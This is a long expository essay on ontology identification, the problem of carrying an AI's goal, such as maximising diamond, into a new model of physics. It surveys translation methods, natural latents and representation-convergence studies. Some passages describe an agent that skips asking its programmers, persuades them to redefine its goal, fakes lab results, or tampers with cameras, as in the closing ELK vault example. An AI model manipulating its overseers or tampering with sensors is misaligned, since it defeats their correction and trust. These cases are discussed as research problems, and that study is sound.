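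## Is there a rule for carrying a goal over to a new model of the world?

De Blanc proposed a rule in 2011 for very small worlds. It matches each state of the new model to one or more states of the old one, and gives the new state the utility of whatever it matches. This doesn't require identifying carbon, or any other object, in the new model.

### How de Blanc's method works

De Blanc treated a model as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent takes an action, the machine moves to a state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. Chance can affect both the move and the reading, so two kinds of table describe the model:

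- T^x gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the agent takes action *x*.
- A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

A subscript 0 marks the tables of the old model, and a subscript 1 those of the new one.

The translation is a map φ from new states to old ones. It can split a new state, for example by sending it 70 per cent to one old state and 30 per cent to another. If U₀ is the old utility function, the utility of a new state *s* is

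$$U_1(s) = \sum_{r} \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

where *r* runs over the old states. The map goes from new to old because the agent now plans with the new states and needs a score for each of them.

De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on how the two models behave, not on how their states were labelled. It should match the models perfectly if they were identical apart from the labels, and nearly perfectly if they were nearly identical. He therefore added a second map, φ⁻¹, which goes from old states to new ones and need not be an exact inverse. He then asked how well each model could reproduce the other's behaviour through these maps. To predict what an action does in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, take the action there, and translate the result back. With good maps, this gives nearly the same answer as using the new model directly.

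He measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q). It is zero when the predicted probabilities Q equal the true ones P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to what really happens. The method adds up the divergence over all the states and picks the maps that minimise

$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) \\
&+ \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}).
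\end{aligned}$$

- The sum with T₁ˣ in front measures how badly the old model predicts movement in the new one, using the detour.
- D(A₁‖A₀φ) measures how badly the old model predicts the new model's sensor readings.
- The terms on the lower line measure the same errors when the new model stands in for the old one.

(De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each of the sensor terms, which leaves tables whose sizes don't fit together. The version here follows his description in words.)

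### A corridor with an extra position

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and stepping into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four positions have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions.

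Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc thought that stopping one step short was just about defensible, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected, and that any other answer would be strange.

His program started from random maps and made small improvements until no small change helped. This can happen at several different maps, called local optima, even when a better map exists elsewhere, so different starts led to different results. The table shows the best map from ten runs. The last column, which isn't in his paper, applies the same map to a different goal, standing at the old third position.

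| New position | Matching old position | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as de Blanc hoped. Translating an old position into the new model and back returns the original position with a probability of at least 0.85, so this round trip loses little information. Translating from the new model to the old one and back works less well for the new middle position, which is recovered only 28 per cent of the time.

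Some error is unavoidable, because four positions can't behave exactly like five. Suppose the agent is at new position 2 and steps right. In the new model, it lands at position 3 for certain. Going through the old model instead, new position 2 translates to old position 2, the step leads to old position 3, and translating back gives a 28 per cent chance of new position 3 and a 72 per cent chance of new position 4. That one prediction adds log₂(1/0.283), or about 1.8 bits, to the total error.

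The corridor is an easy test, though, because only one position in each model produces the right end's sensor reading. The sensor terms alone are therefore enough to match the two right ends. A goal of getting that reading, which is the kind of goal about inputs that de Blanc had rejected, would have led to the same behaviour.

The old third position is a better test because the agent can't directly observe when it is there. That position was both third from the left and second from the right in the old corridor, but these are different places in the new one. The map gives the full score to the second from the right and about half to the third from the left. The programmer might have meant either, and the two models contain no evidence about which.

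### What the method would need for atoms and quantum fields

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. The two maps for the corridor contain 40 numbers. But a toy world with 100 sites, each empty or holding one carbon atom, has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, and a table of movements between them would have about 10⁶⁰ entries. Yudkowsky's imaginary computer could be large enough for this. It could also try every map to some chosen precision, so it wouldn't get stuck in a local optimum.

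The method faces other obstacles that more computing power would not remove. It needs a finite list of states, but quantum fields vary continuously. It also assumes that both models use the same time steps, actions and sensor readings, but an agent studying physics may need shorter time steps and will probably build new instruments. De Blanc listed these as problems for later work.

He expected two models of the same reality to resemble it, and therefore each other. This is plausible for two corridors. But classical carbon atoms can't decay and real ones can, so every map between classical and nuclear physics will make some errors. The method minimises the total error and counts every state equally, so it could choose a map that fits an enormous number of states without carbon but does badly on the few that contain diamonds, the only ones that matter to the goal.

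A working map would also determine, unintentionally, what counts toward the goal in some cases. It would probably match carbon-12 and carbon-14 to the same classical atom, because they form the same bonds, so the agent would count both toward its goal. That may be the right answer, but the method would reach it only because it made the predictions fit.

Larger models need a way to translate features without listing every state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines one for ontologies that describe each outcome by a list of numbers. Write λ for the old list and λ̂ for the new one. A linear ontology translation is a table Ψ for which

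$$\Psi \hat\lambda = \lambda,$$

so that every old feature is a weighted sum of new ones. If the old utility was *w* · λ, where *w* holds the weight of each feature, the agent can now compute it as *w* · Ψλ̂. Suppose the old list had one entry for carbon atoms and the new list has separate entries for carbon-12, carbon-13 and carbon-14. Then Ψ adds them together, and the goal carries over exactly.

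This works whenever the old feature was a correct but coarse description of the world. It doesn't help if the old feature was "indestructible carbon atoms", because no such atoms exist. The programmer would want Ψ to correct the mistake, but the definition requires Ψ to reproduce the old feature.

### Models that agree on predictions but not on structure

De Blanc's method has the best chance when the two models make the same predictions. Even then, their hidden states may have little in common. In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied machines very similar to de Blanc's and asked whether all the machines that make the same predictions simplify to a common one. Simplifying a machine means merging its states while preserving the probabilities of what happens next. Cifuentes allowed some error in those probabilities, on a scale from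 0 to 1.

For some quite simple patterns of behaviour, there is no rule for carrying a goal over to a new model of the world. Cifuentes proved that, for one such pattern, there is no single machine to which every exact implementation can be simplified with an error below one half. If that machine must itself make exactly the right predictions, none exists even when an error of 0.99 is allowed. *AI in a vat* (2025) had found a related problem, that merging the equivalent states of a single machine usually doesn't produce the smallest machine with the same predictions.

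Cifuentes's result undermines the expectation that two good models of the same world must have matching parts. It doesn't prove that de Blanc's method fails, because Cifuentes's simplifications send each state to a single state, while de Blanc's map can split a state among several. Cifuentes also does not discuss goals.

Earlier work had found two restrictions that restore a common structure, and Cifuentes studied whether they still do so when the machines' predictions differ slightly. One is to represent states as vectors and allow "negative" probabilities, which gives linear machines. If a finite number of dimensions is enough, the smallest linear machine for a given pattern is unique apart from the choice of coordinates. Cifuentes proved that if another machine's predictions differ only slightly, its smallest linear version can be translated with an error proportional to the difference.

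The other restriction is that a machine's hidden state must contain no information about the future that the agent couldn't get from its past actions and readings. Each pattern then has a unique smallest machine, but Cifuentes showed that even when two patterns differ by less than one part in a million overall, translating between their smallest machines can produce an error of at least one half. This happens when the patterns differ greatly after some very unlikely sequence of events. To rule it out, Cifuentes required the two patterns' predictions to be close after every possible sequence, however unlikely.

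That requirement matters for an agent with a goal because the agent acts to bring about situations that would otherwise be rare, such as a galaxy full of diamond. Two models that give the same predictions for ordinary events may give different ones for such situations.

### Natural latents

Some concepts might survive a change of model better than others. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many different minds learning about the same world would settle on much the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) later proved a theorem about when such agreement is guaranteed.

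They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between these parts with a hidden variable, which they call a latent. Alice's latent is Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
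- **Redundancy:** either part is enough to work out Λ without the other. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H is the average uncertainty that remains, in bits.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets both conditions. Any reasonably large portion of the gas is enough to determine the temperature. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion is almost no help in predicting the motion in a distant one.

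The theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

The "if" part holds because anything that X₁ and X₂ both reveal is information they share, and all of their shared information passes through Bob's latent, so his latent must contain Alice's. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since knowing X₁ leaves nothing more to learn about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition.

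The result holds even with small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a biased coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and after seeing one, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. Anyone who knows the bias therefore has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

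Not everything has a natural latent. An exact one exists only if each of the two parts reveals the same fact with certainty, and the parts are otherwise independent. For physical objects, Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents to be approximate.

### Would "diamond" meet the conditions?

We can apply Wentworth and Lorell's definitions to diamond, though they do not discuss it. For a cut stone, X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of its two halves, and the latent is whether the stone is diamond.

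Redundancy nearly holds, since an X-ray or hardness test on either half would show what the stone is made of. Mediation fails because, even if we know that the stone is diamond, we can still infer a lot about one half from the other, such as its temperature, its impurities and which way the crystal is facing. A natural latent for the stone would have to include all of these.

So "diamond" alone is not a natural latent. Neither is the majority in the coin example, because two batches with a majority of heads will still tend to have similar numbers of heads. But the concept being translated doesn't have to be a natural latent, because Wentworth and Lorell's proof requires only redundancy for that concept and mediation for the latent in the other model. If the new physics explains everything that the two halves of the stone have in common, its explanation must therefore determine whether the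 stone is diamond. This is encouraging, because a concept of diamond could then survive even a complete change in the rest of physics.

The proof also suggests how to find the concept. For each value of the new latent, the agent could use the new model to predict the state of one half, then apply its old test for diamond to that prediction.

But the old test has to make sense in the new model. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to describe X₁ and X₂ in the same terms. If they describe them as lists of classical atoms, a quantum model won't contain those lists, which is how AIXI-atomic failed. The programmer could instead use two parts of the webcam image as X₁ and X₂, but redundancy would then make the latent a function of the agent's inputs, which can't distinguish diamonds from a film of them. The programmer would need descriptions that are more than sensor readings but don't depend on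 a particular theory of matter. Laboratory test results might come close, although an agent could fake those too.

A diamond maximiser also has to know how much diamond there is, because its reward depends on the amount. The theorem covers only the kind of material, and half a stone doesn't reveal the size of the other half. To measure the amount, the agent would have to divide the world into regions, classify each one and add up the sizes of the diamond ones, so the new model would also need a way to represent regions and sizes.

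Redundancy can also fail once an agent starts to exploit it. Jewellers have sold doublets, which are stones with a thin slice of diamond on top of a cheaper material. If one in 10,000 stones with a diamond top is a doublet, seeing the top leaves only about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the base, so redundancy holds almost perfectly. But an agent that tested only the tops would have a reason to make nothing but doublets. The guarantee is an average over the situations that the two models predict, and the agent's actions can change which situations occur.

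### Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

A theorem about what must happen doesn't settle what usually happens, but Wentworth and Lorell argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they hear it. Artificial neural networks offer more direct evidence, because researchers can train two of them separately and compare the results.

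A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represented images more similarly to one another. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they checked whether the other images the vision model placed nearest to it matched the captions the language model placed nearest to its caption. The match was closer for better language models.

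The agreement was low in absolute terms. It reached 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, which means the models shared, on average, between one and two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Unrelated representations of 1,024 items would score about 0.01 (10/1,023) by chance, so the models clearly have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

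They also gave reasons for caution. Their mathematical argument strictly applies only when each kind of data contains all the information about the underlying world, and pictures and captions do not. They expected convergence in systems that are good at many tasks, but not necessarily in specialised ones, which may find shortcuts. AI researchers also often try to imitate human reasoning, so networks may resemble one another partly because similar people built them for similar purposes.

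Part of the trend came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance, and that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so more layers give more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

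They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. With linear CKA, a standard measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure of agreement on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on how far apart things are.

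Later papers disagree about how much of the overall structure converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement on relations between items extends beyond close neighbours and survives correction, though it weakens when the measure requires closer agreement on distances. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more sceptical. It reports that untrained language models with random settings scored 0.864 for similarity on CKA, while trained models scored 0.612. This result seriously undermines the use of a high score as evidence of shared concepts. It is weaker evidence against convergence itself, because CKA is the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found misleading without correction.

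*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but adds that researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. That question matters more for a diamond maximiser, because a goal of making diamond depends on where diamond ends and something else begins. Two networks might both place diamonds near sapphires and engagement rings and still have different boundaries for diamond.

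Most of these studies also concern networks that process fixed images or text. A diamond maximiser would need a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence in such models as largely unexplored.

### Translating between networks

Similarity scores show only that two networks have something in common. Translating one network's representations into another's is a more useful test for carrying over a goal. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for networks that represent passages of text. Their translator, vec2vec, learns from a million passages processed by one network and another million processed by the other, with no passage in both sets.

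Like de Blanc, Jha and colleagues used a pair of maps, one in each direction. They trained the maps so that:

- a separate network could not tell translated representations from real ones;
- translating a representation there and back returned nearly the original;
- passages that were similar before translation stayed similar afterwards.

The researchers tested the translator by taking a passage that one network had processed, translating its representation, and looking for the closest match among 8,192 representations from the other network. On the kind of text used in training, the closest match was the right passage between 82 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of networks. Without translation, the rate was close to zero for most pairs. The exceptions were pairs among three networks based on the same earlier model, BERT, which matched almost perfectly. Those pairs provide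 little evidence about whether different designs lead to the same concepts.

This is much stronger evidence than a similarity score. The translator had no shared examples to copy, so it must have relied on structure the networks had in common. Vec2vec worked without anything like the sensor readings that both models shared in de Blanc's method.

The translations were less reliable on unfamiliar text. For one pair of networks, the success rate was 84 per cent on ordinary questions and answers, 53 per cent on tweets and 1 per cent on medical records. Other pairs did much better on the medical records, and some scored 100 per cent. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result, much as de Blanc did with his corridor.

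A translated goal would face a harder version of this test. The agent would use it to judge materials and situations new to both models, and would search for the ones that scored highest. If the translation gave something worthless a high score, the agent would be likely to find it. These networks also learned from text written by people who share roughly the same picture of the world. No experiment of this kind has compared a network that represents only classical atoms with one that has learned to represent quantum fields without being taught to.

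### Stating the goal in terms of computations

Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism (2021) would avoid having to translate goals by stating them in terms that don't depend on physics. In this theory, an agent's goal is about which computations the universe runs and what their results are. Adding 2 and 3 is the same computation whether the computer is made of classical atoms or quantum fields, so a change in physics need not change the goal.

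This may suit a goal about minds, if minds are computations, but it is harder to see how it could express a goal about diamond. A programmer could try to describe the behaviour of a diamond's atoms as a computation. An accurate simulation of a diamond would run the same computation, though, so the agent might fill the universe with computers simulating diamonds. To rule that out, the goal would have to distinguish real diamonds from simulated ones, most obviously by saying what a real diamond is made of.

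## Could the agent be shown what diamond is?

All the translation rules so far start from an old goal and an old model. A programmer could instead give the agent a way to find diamond in whatever model it currently uses, and have it look again whenever the model changes, so that there is nothing to translate. The Arbital entry suggests identifying diamond by description or by labelled example. Both methods require a model with parts that someone can identify, so the entry begins by restricting the kinds of model the agent may use.

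### Models with readable parts

AIXI's hypotheses can be any programs, and nobody knows how to find a diamond in an arbitrary program. AIXI-atomic's hypotheses are all readable, but they share a physics that is false. Arbital looks for something in between, a form of explanation that people can read but that leaves the physics open. It calls this a transparent prior. (A prior is the set of hypotheses an agent starts with and the probability it gives to each.)

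The entry's example, which it calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network. This is a list of variables, with a rule for how each one depends on some of the others a moment earlier:

$$P(x^{t+1} \mid x^{t}) = \prod_i P(x_i^{t+1} \mid \mathrm{pa}_i^{t})$$

Here x_i is the value of variable *i*, the superscripts are moments in time, and pa_i stands for the variables that directly influence *i*.

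Suppose a webcam watches a box, and a network models the scene with three variables: whether the box contains a diamond, whether the lamp is on, and what the webcam shows. The picture depends on the box and the lamp, while the contents of the box depend only on what was there before. The diamond is therefore a cause of the picture in this network, so a goal can refer to "the cause of a picture of a diamond". That phrase would have no meaning if the model were an arbitrary program.

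These networks can imitate any machine with a limited number of bits of memory, because each bit can be a variable whose next value depends on the current bits. This generality is also a weakness. A network's variables could be the bits of a simulated computer running a program that simulates the world. Such a network would be readable only in the sense that someone could look up which bits influence, say, bit 9,122. Arbital accepts that the method might fail if the network has no more natural way to represent the environment.

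A plain list of variables is also clumsy for a world full of objects. Describing a room with a thousand stones takes a thousand sets of variables, and the rules for how stones behave have to be repeated for each stone. Arbital therefore calls for a richer language that can represent objects, causes and nested categories. The simplest good explanation of the webcam images might then already contain a category for diamond. The programmers wouldn't know in advance which category it was (number 803,844, say), but they would know where to find the list of categories.

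This hope seems more reasonable for a limited agent than for Yudkowsky's. People and neural networks form categories largely because they can't track every atom. An agent with unlimited computing power could predict each image directly from its fundamental physics, and adding a category for diamond would only make the hypothesis longer. If the agent gives shorter hypotheses more probability, the most probable one might contain no such category. Unlimited computing power, which was meant to make the problem easier, therefore removes one of the reasons for a model to contain anything a programmer would recognise.

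### Searching for something that fits a description

If programmers understand the form of the agent's models well enough to guess what diamond would look like in them, they can write a program that searches for it. Arbital describes the target without physical terms, as an object made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third. The object must share things of the first kind with four similar objects in a tetrahedral structure. The three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the program can search without those names. When the agent revises its physics, it runs the program again and pursues what the program finds.

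Taken literally, this description is narrower than Yudkowsky's definition. It requires six neutrons, so it excludes carbon-13, which makes up about 1 per cent of natural carbon. It also excludes any atom with a carbon-13 neighbour, because that neighbour doesn't count as a similar object, so about 5 per cent of the atoms in a natural diamond would score nothing. This would do little harm, since the agent could build with pure carbon-12, but it shows how easily a description can exclude more than its author intended.

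AIXI-atomic's programmer couldn't have used this description, because the model didn't include protons. A shorter one, "things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron", would have worked both before and after the discovery of the nucleus. But it also fits silicon and the ball-and-stick model of a diamond in a chemistry classroom. It fits ordinary ice too, in which each water molecule has weaker bonds to four others in roughly this arrangement. An agent with this goal might well prefer ice, which is plentiful and easy to make.

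So a programmer has to choose between a short description that also fits other materials and a long one that new physics could easily contradict. Combining several descriptions would help. The agent could require that a material has the tetrahedral structure, scratches almost everything and burns to carbon dioxide. These tests would exclude ice and plastic, and they are unlikely to all fail at once. The programmer would still have to specify what the agent should do when the tests gave different results.

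Arbital proposes studying the method in a toy world. An agent learns a simple network from its inputs, and its goal concerns the cause of the cause of what it sees. A program has to find that cause in the learned model so that the agent can pursue it. Later versions would add information that changes the model, and then worlds in which the model's structure depends on chance details of how the learning started. Hibbard's three-variable world comes close to the first version, but his agent never had to find its hidden variable again in a different kind of model.

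### Learning from labelled pictures

Programmers could show the agent examples instead of describing diamond. A jeweller might photograph 10,000 stones and label each picture "diamond" or "not diamond". The agent would then search its model for whatever causes the pictures labelled "diamond", and take that as its goal. This is much closer to how people learn the word, and it doesn't require anyone to know what diamonds are made of.

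The difficulty is that the stone is only one cause of a labelled picture. Others include the light, the camera, the photographer's decision to point it at the stone and, for the label, the jeweller's opinion. If the jeweller was right about all 10,000 stones, "the stone is diamond" and "the jeweller thinks the stone is diamond" fit the labels equally well.

Suppose the agent gives each of these explanations a probability of 50 per cent and expects typing errors in 2 per cent of the labels. Even a million stones that the jeweller judged correctly would leave it at 50 per cent, because both explanations predict the same labels for them. But suppose the jeweller mistakes a piece of glass for a diamond, a laboratory test catches the mistake, and the final label is "not diamond". That label has a probability of 0.98 if labels record what the stone is and 0.02 if they record what the jeweller thinks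 it is, so this one case raises the probability of the first explanation to 98 per cent.

But a third explanation also fits this case, that the label follows the laboratory's verdict. However good the checking, the labels will match what the best-informed labeller believed at least as well as they match the truth about the stones, because that person supplied them. More examples can rule out the explanation that the labels follow a careless jeweller's opinion. But the agent can favour the stone itself over the most careful opinion available only if it has some further preference, such as one for simpler causes.

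Animals deal with a related problem when they look for food. Evolution couldn't equip them with the chemical formulas for the sugars and proteins they need, so they evolved tongues and noses whose signals were usually good evidence of nutrients. This works well until an animal learns to produce the signal easily without the nutrient, as humans did when they invented artificial sweeteners.

Arbital also describes "Christiano's hack", a danger that arises if the agent is intelligent enough to think about superintelligences far away. Suppose the agent expects one of them to run 999 simulated copies of it, each receiving the same pictures as the original. If the agent considers itself equally likely to be any of the copies or the original, it is 99.9 per cent sure that it is in a simulation. The most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds is then whatever the superintelligence has chosen.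 The superintelligence could use this to change what "diamond" refers to, without ever contacting the agent.

The figure depends on how the agent divides its belief among copies, which is disputed. The unreflective version of the problem also rules out this case, because it excludes agents that predict or resemble the diamond maximiser. Outside that version, though, a powerful stranger could influence a goal defined as "the most probable cause of these pictures".

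### Simulating the physics by hand

With enough computing power, programmers could write their own simulation of physics, in which they know where the diamonds are, and choose an agent by its results in that simulation. They might then not need to look inside the agent's model.

Physicists would first write as detailed a simulator of the known laws of physics as they could. They would then have to identify which of the possible universes is ours. They could enter approximate facts, such as that a certain region contains between 5 and 10 billion roughly human-shaped systems, along with precise readings from sensors around the Earth. The computer would simulate every universe that started roughly as ours did and discard those that contradicted the facts.

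Next, the programmers would choose what to put on an ordinary supercomputer. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible contents, a huge but finite number. For each of them, the big computer would insert the supercomputer with those contents into the simulated universe, run the universe forward and add up the diamond. The programmers would then build the supercomputer with the contents that produced the most diamond. Nobody would need to know how that machine represents diamonds, or even whether it has a goal.

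Errors in the simulation might not ruin this, surprising as that seems. A supercomputer's memory can't hold the positions of all the molecules in distant galaxies, so a design that fills those galaxies with diamond has to work out what to do when it gets there. It therefore can't rely on most of the details the physicists got wrong. Averaging the score over many slightly different universes would strengthen this effect, since a design tailored to one of them would do badly in the others.

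The plan has several other problems:

- Every simulated universe might contradict the facts, or many very different ones might survive. The physicists would then have to revise their laws and start again, perhaps for decades.
- The simulator may not be detailed enough to show bonds between atoms. It could use a rule such as "material X becomes diamond after process Y", but the computer might then choose a design that applies process Y to everything.
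- A full simulation of our universe would include the big computer, which would be running the same simulation. The programmers would have to seal the computer in a box and leave the inside of the box out.
- A search through so many universes would come across some that contain intelligent beings. If the physicists examined those universes in detail, the beings might find ways to mislead them.

The plan also simulates only the physics known when the design is chosen. A design that could exploit undiscovered laws would get no credit for that ability, because the simulation would not include those laws.

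This has the same problem as AIXI-atomic. Suppose the physicists know only classical atoms. One candidate agent cares about type-6 objects, and another would transfer its goal sensibly to nuclei if it ever discovered them. In a universe without nuclei, they behave identically and get the same score. The computer therefore can't use the scores to select the second over the first, although only the second would make diamonds in the real world.

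One possible repair is to simulate universes with several different kinds of underlying physics and choose a design that makes diamonds in all of them. This would favour agents whose goals survive a change of ontology. People would have to write a rule for counting diamonds in each kind of physics, but they can do that for theories they have invented themselves. The chosen agent might also cope with a physics nobody had thought of, though nothing guarantees it. The plan can't be carried out on a real computer because it requires trying every possible design.

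### Asking the programmers

Descriptions and examples will sometimes leave the agent with several possible meanings of "diamond". It could assign a probability to each meaning and maximise the weighted average of their scores. Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead, especially when the meanings call for different plans.

Averaging is dangerous because even an unlikely interpretation can determine the agent's plans if it makes the goal much easier to achieve. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that only carbon crystal counts and 10 per cent sure that silicon crystal counts too. On a rocky planet, it can make either 1 unit of carbon crystal or 100 units of silicon crystal. The carbon plan scores 1 for certain. The silicon plan scores 0.1 × 100 = 10 on average, so the agent makes silicon crystal, even though it is 90 per cent sure that silicon crystal is worthless.

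If the agent could ask first, it would expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, which is only a small improvement. If asking reduced its output by more than about 8 per cent, perhaps through delay, the agent would do better by its own reckoning to make silicon without asking. So the programmers can't rely on uncertainty alone to make the agent ask. They would have to make asking a rule, or prevent the agent from averaging over interpretations.

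The agent also mustn't influence the programmers' answer. If "diamond" means whatever they say tomorrow, the agent has a reason to persuade them that silicon counts, since it would then get 100 instead of 1. Arbital says that a solution should include a proof that the agent has no such motive. It suggests that the agent treat what counts as diamond as a fact about the past, so that the programmers' answer is evidence of what they meant. Talking them into a different answer would then only destroy the evidence.

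A larger worry is that the agent has to know who the programmers are. As with AIXI-atomic, new physics could invalidate a description of them in terms of atoms. The agent couldn't then ask the programmers for clarification, because it couldn't identify them.

The programmers could define an answer as whatever someone types on a particular keyboard. The keyboard's signals are inputs, so new physics doesn't change them, but the agent could send the signals itself. The programmers might try a more general definition that would still apply if the agent got a new keyboard or camera, but they would then face the problem of ontology identification again. Arbital doesn't claim to have a solution, and says only that builders should record the dependency whichever option they choose.

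Programmers may be easier for the AI to identify than diamonds. Arbital points out that they are the agents that caused the AI's code to exist, and this description doesn't mention atoms. It would probably still apply after any change in the AI's theory of physics that allowed for agents and causes, although "agent" is harder to define than "carbon".

People could also read the AI's model themselves each time it changed and mark the part that stood for diamond. Arbital suggests this might work for an AI that only carries out orders and doesn't rewrite itself, as long as its updates come slowly enough or leave some familiar level of the model mostly unchanged. Arbital therefore lists ontology identification among the problems that builders are more likely to avoid in practice.

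### Is the problem an artefact of the example?

A commenter under the Arbital entry objected that this regress arises only if someone defines "programmer" by hand. Indirect specification gives an agent its goal through examples, language or questions to people, rather than through a formula over its world model. The commenter wrote that every serious proposal of this kind defines the agent's behaviour directly in terms of what it perceives, without first picking out the programmer in an ontology.

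On this view, the agent learned what a programmer is from experience, and it can use the same method again under its new physics. Let *e* be everything the agent has seen and heard, M₀ its old model and M₁ its new one. The method, R, takes *e* and a model, and returns whatever "programmer" refers to. When the model changes, the agent computes R(*e*, M₁) without having to translate R(*e*, M₀), so it doesn't matter that the old model's atoms have no counterpart in the new one.

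People seem to work like this. A child who learns chemistry still knows who her mother is, because her years of evidence about her mother apply whatever her mother turns out to be made of. The commenter added that the agent's beliefs about the programmer would probably adjust automatically, and would even help it form its new beliefs about physics. A theory that implied there were no programmers would poorly explain the conversations the agent had already had with them.

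Six months and several discussions later, the commenter still thought the concern was serious and reported that Nick Bostrom had raised it independently. The commenter had also broadened the objection, writing that the whole difficulty looked like "an artifact of the toy example of diamond-maximization". Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. Everyone agrees that this approach would be hopeless for human values, and it is nearly as hopeless for diamonds, so its failure reveals little about the methods anyone would really use.

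If any workable way of teaching an AI what people want must cope with changes in the AI's picture of the world, researchers might reasonably start by studying those changes. They might also reasonably decide not to study them separately, because a solution to the main problem of teaching the AI what people want would have to handle them anyway. Computer scientists often face the same choice about other problems.

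The objection defeats the regress as Arbital first describes it. An agent that identifies people by its evidence about them has no reason to lose them when it discovers quarks. But the agent now depends on R, and as we have seen, R can go wrong because the evidence about diamonds fits "diamond" and "what the labeller thinks is diamond" equally well. If R picked out the labeller's opinions under the old physics, running it again on a new model will pick them out again.

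Defining behaviour in terms of perceptions doesn't avoid this problem either. As with AIXI, if the goal depends on how much diamond there really is, working that out from the inputs still requires a way to find diamonds in a model of the world.

An AI that learns values by watching people shows where the problem would reappear. Suppose it has worked out someone's own picture of the world, with the utility function U_H that she applies to it. The AI also has a better model of its own. It could use what it has learned in three ways:

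1. It could imitate her, which needs no translation but gives an AI that is no more capable than she is.
2. It could search for plans that look good in her picture of the world. This needs no translation either. But if she knows nothing about microscopic machines, her picture will show a plan full of them as having no effect, however much harm they would do.
3. It could predict the results with its own model, and translate each predicted history *h* into her terms with a map *f*, giving a score of E[U_H(f(h))].

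Only the last option uses everything the AI knows, and the map *f* is very similar to the one de Blanc was looking for. The map would also have to be right for almost every history, because a thorough search could exploit a single mistake.

The commenter agreed that there seems to be a real problem about "getting agents to actually care about stuff in the real world", but found ontology identification a strange way to describe or attack it. The commenter also said that MIRI researchers, when pressed, fell back on a subtler justification that nobody had published in full. That is a fair complaint about the presentation. A better example would let the AI learn its concepts and still leave a gap between the diamonds and the evidence for them.

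### Eliciting latent knowledge

Six years after the diamond maximiser, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, published a problem of this kind in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The problem starts with a model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions will tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look good whatever is really happening. The model may well represent the tampering, since it needs to do so to predict the pictures, and the difficulty is how to get the model to report it.

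Their main example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI controls the vault's defences, and the owner watches through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the owner sees nothing wrong. The prediction model might still represent both the theft and the photograph.

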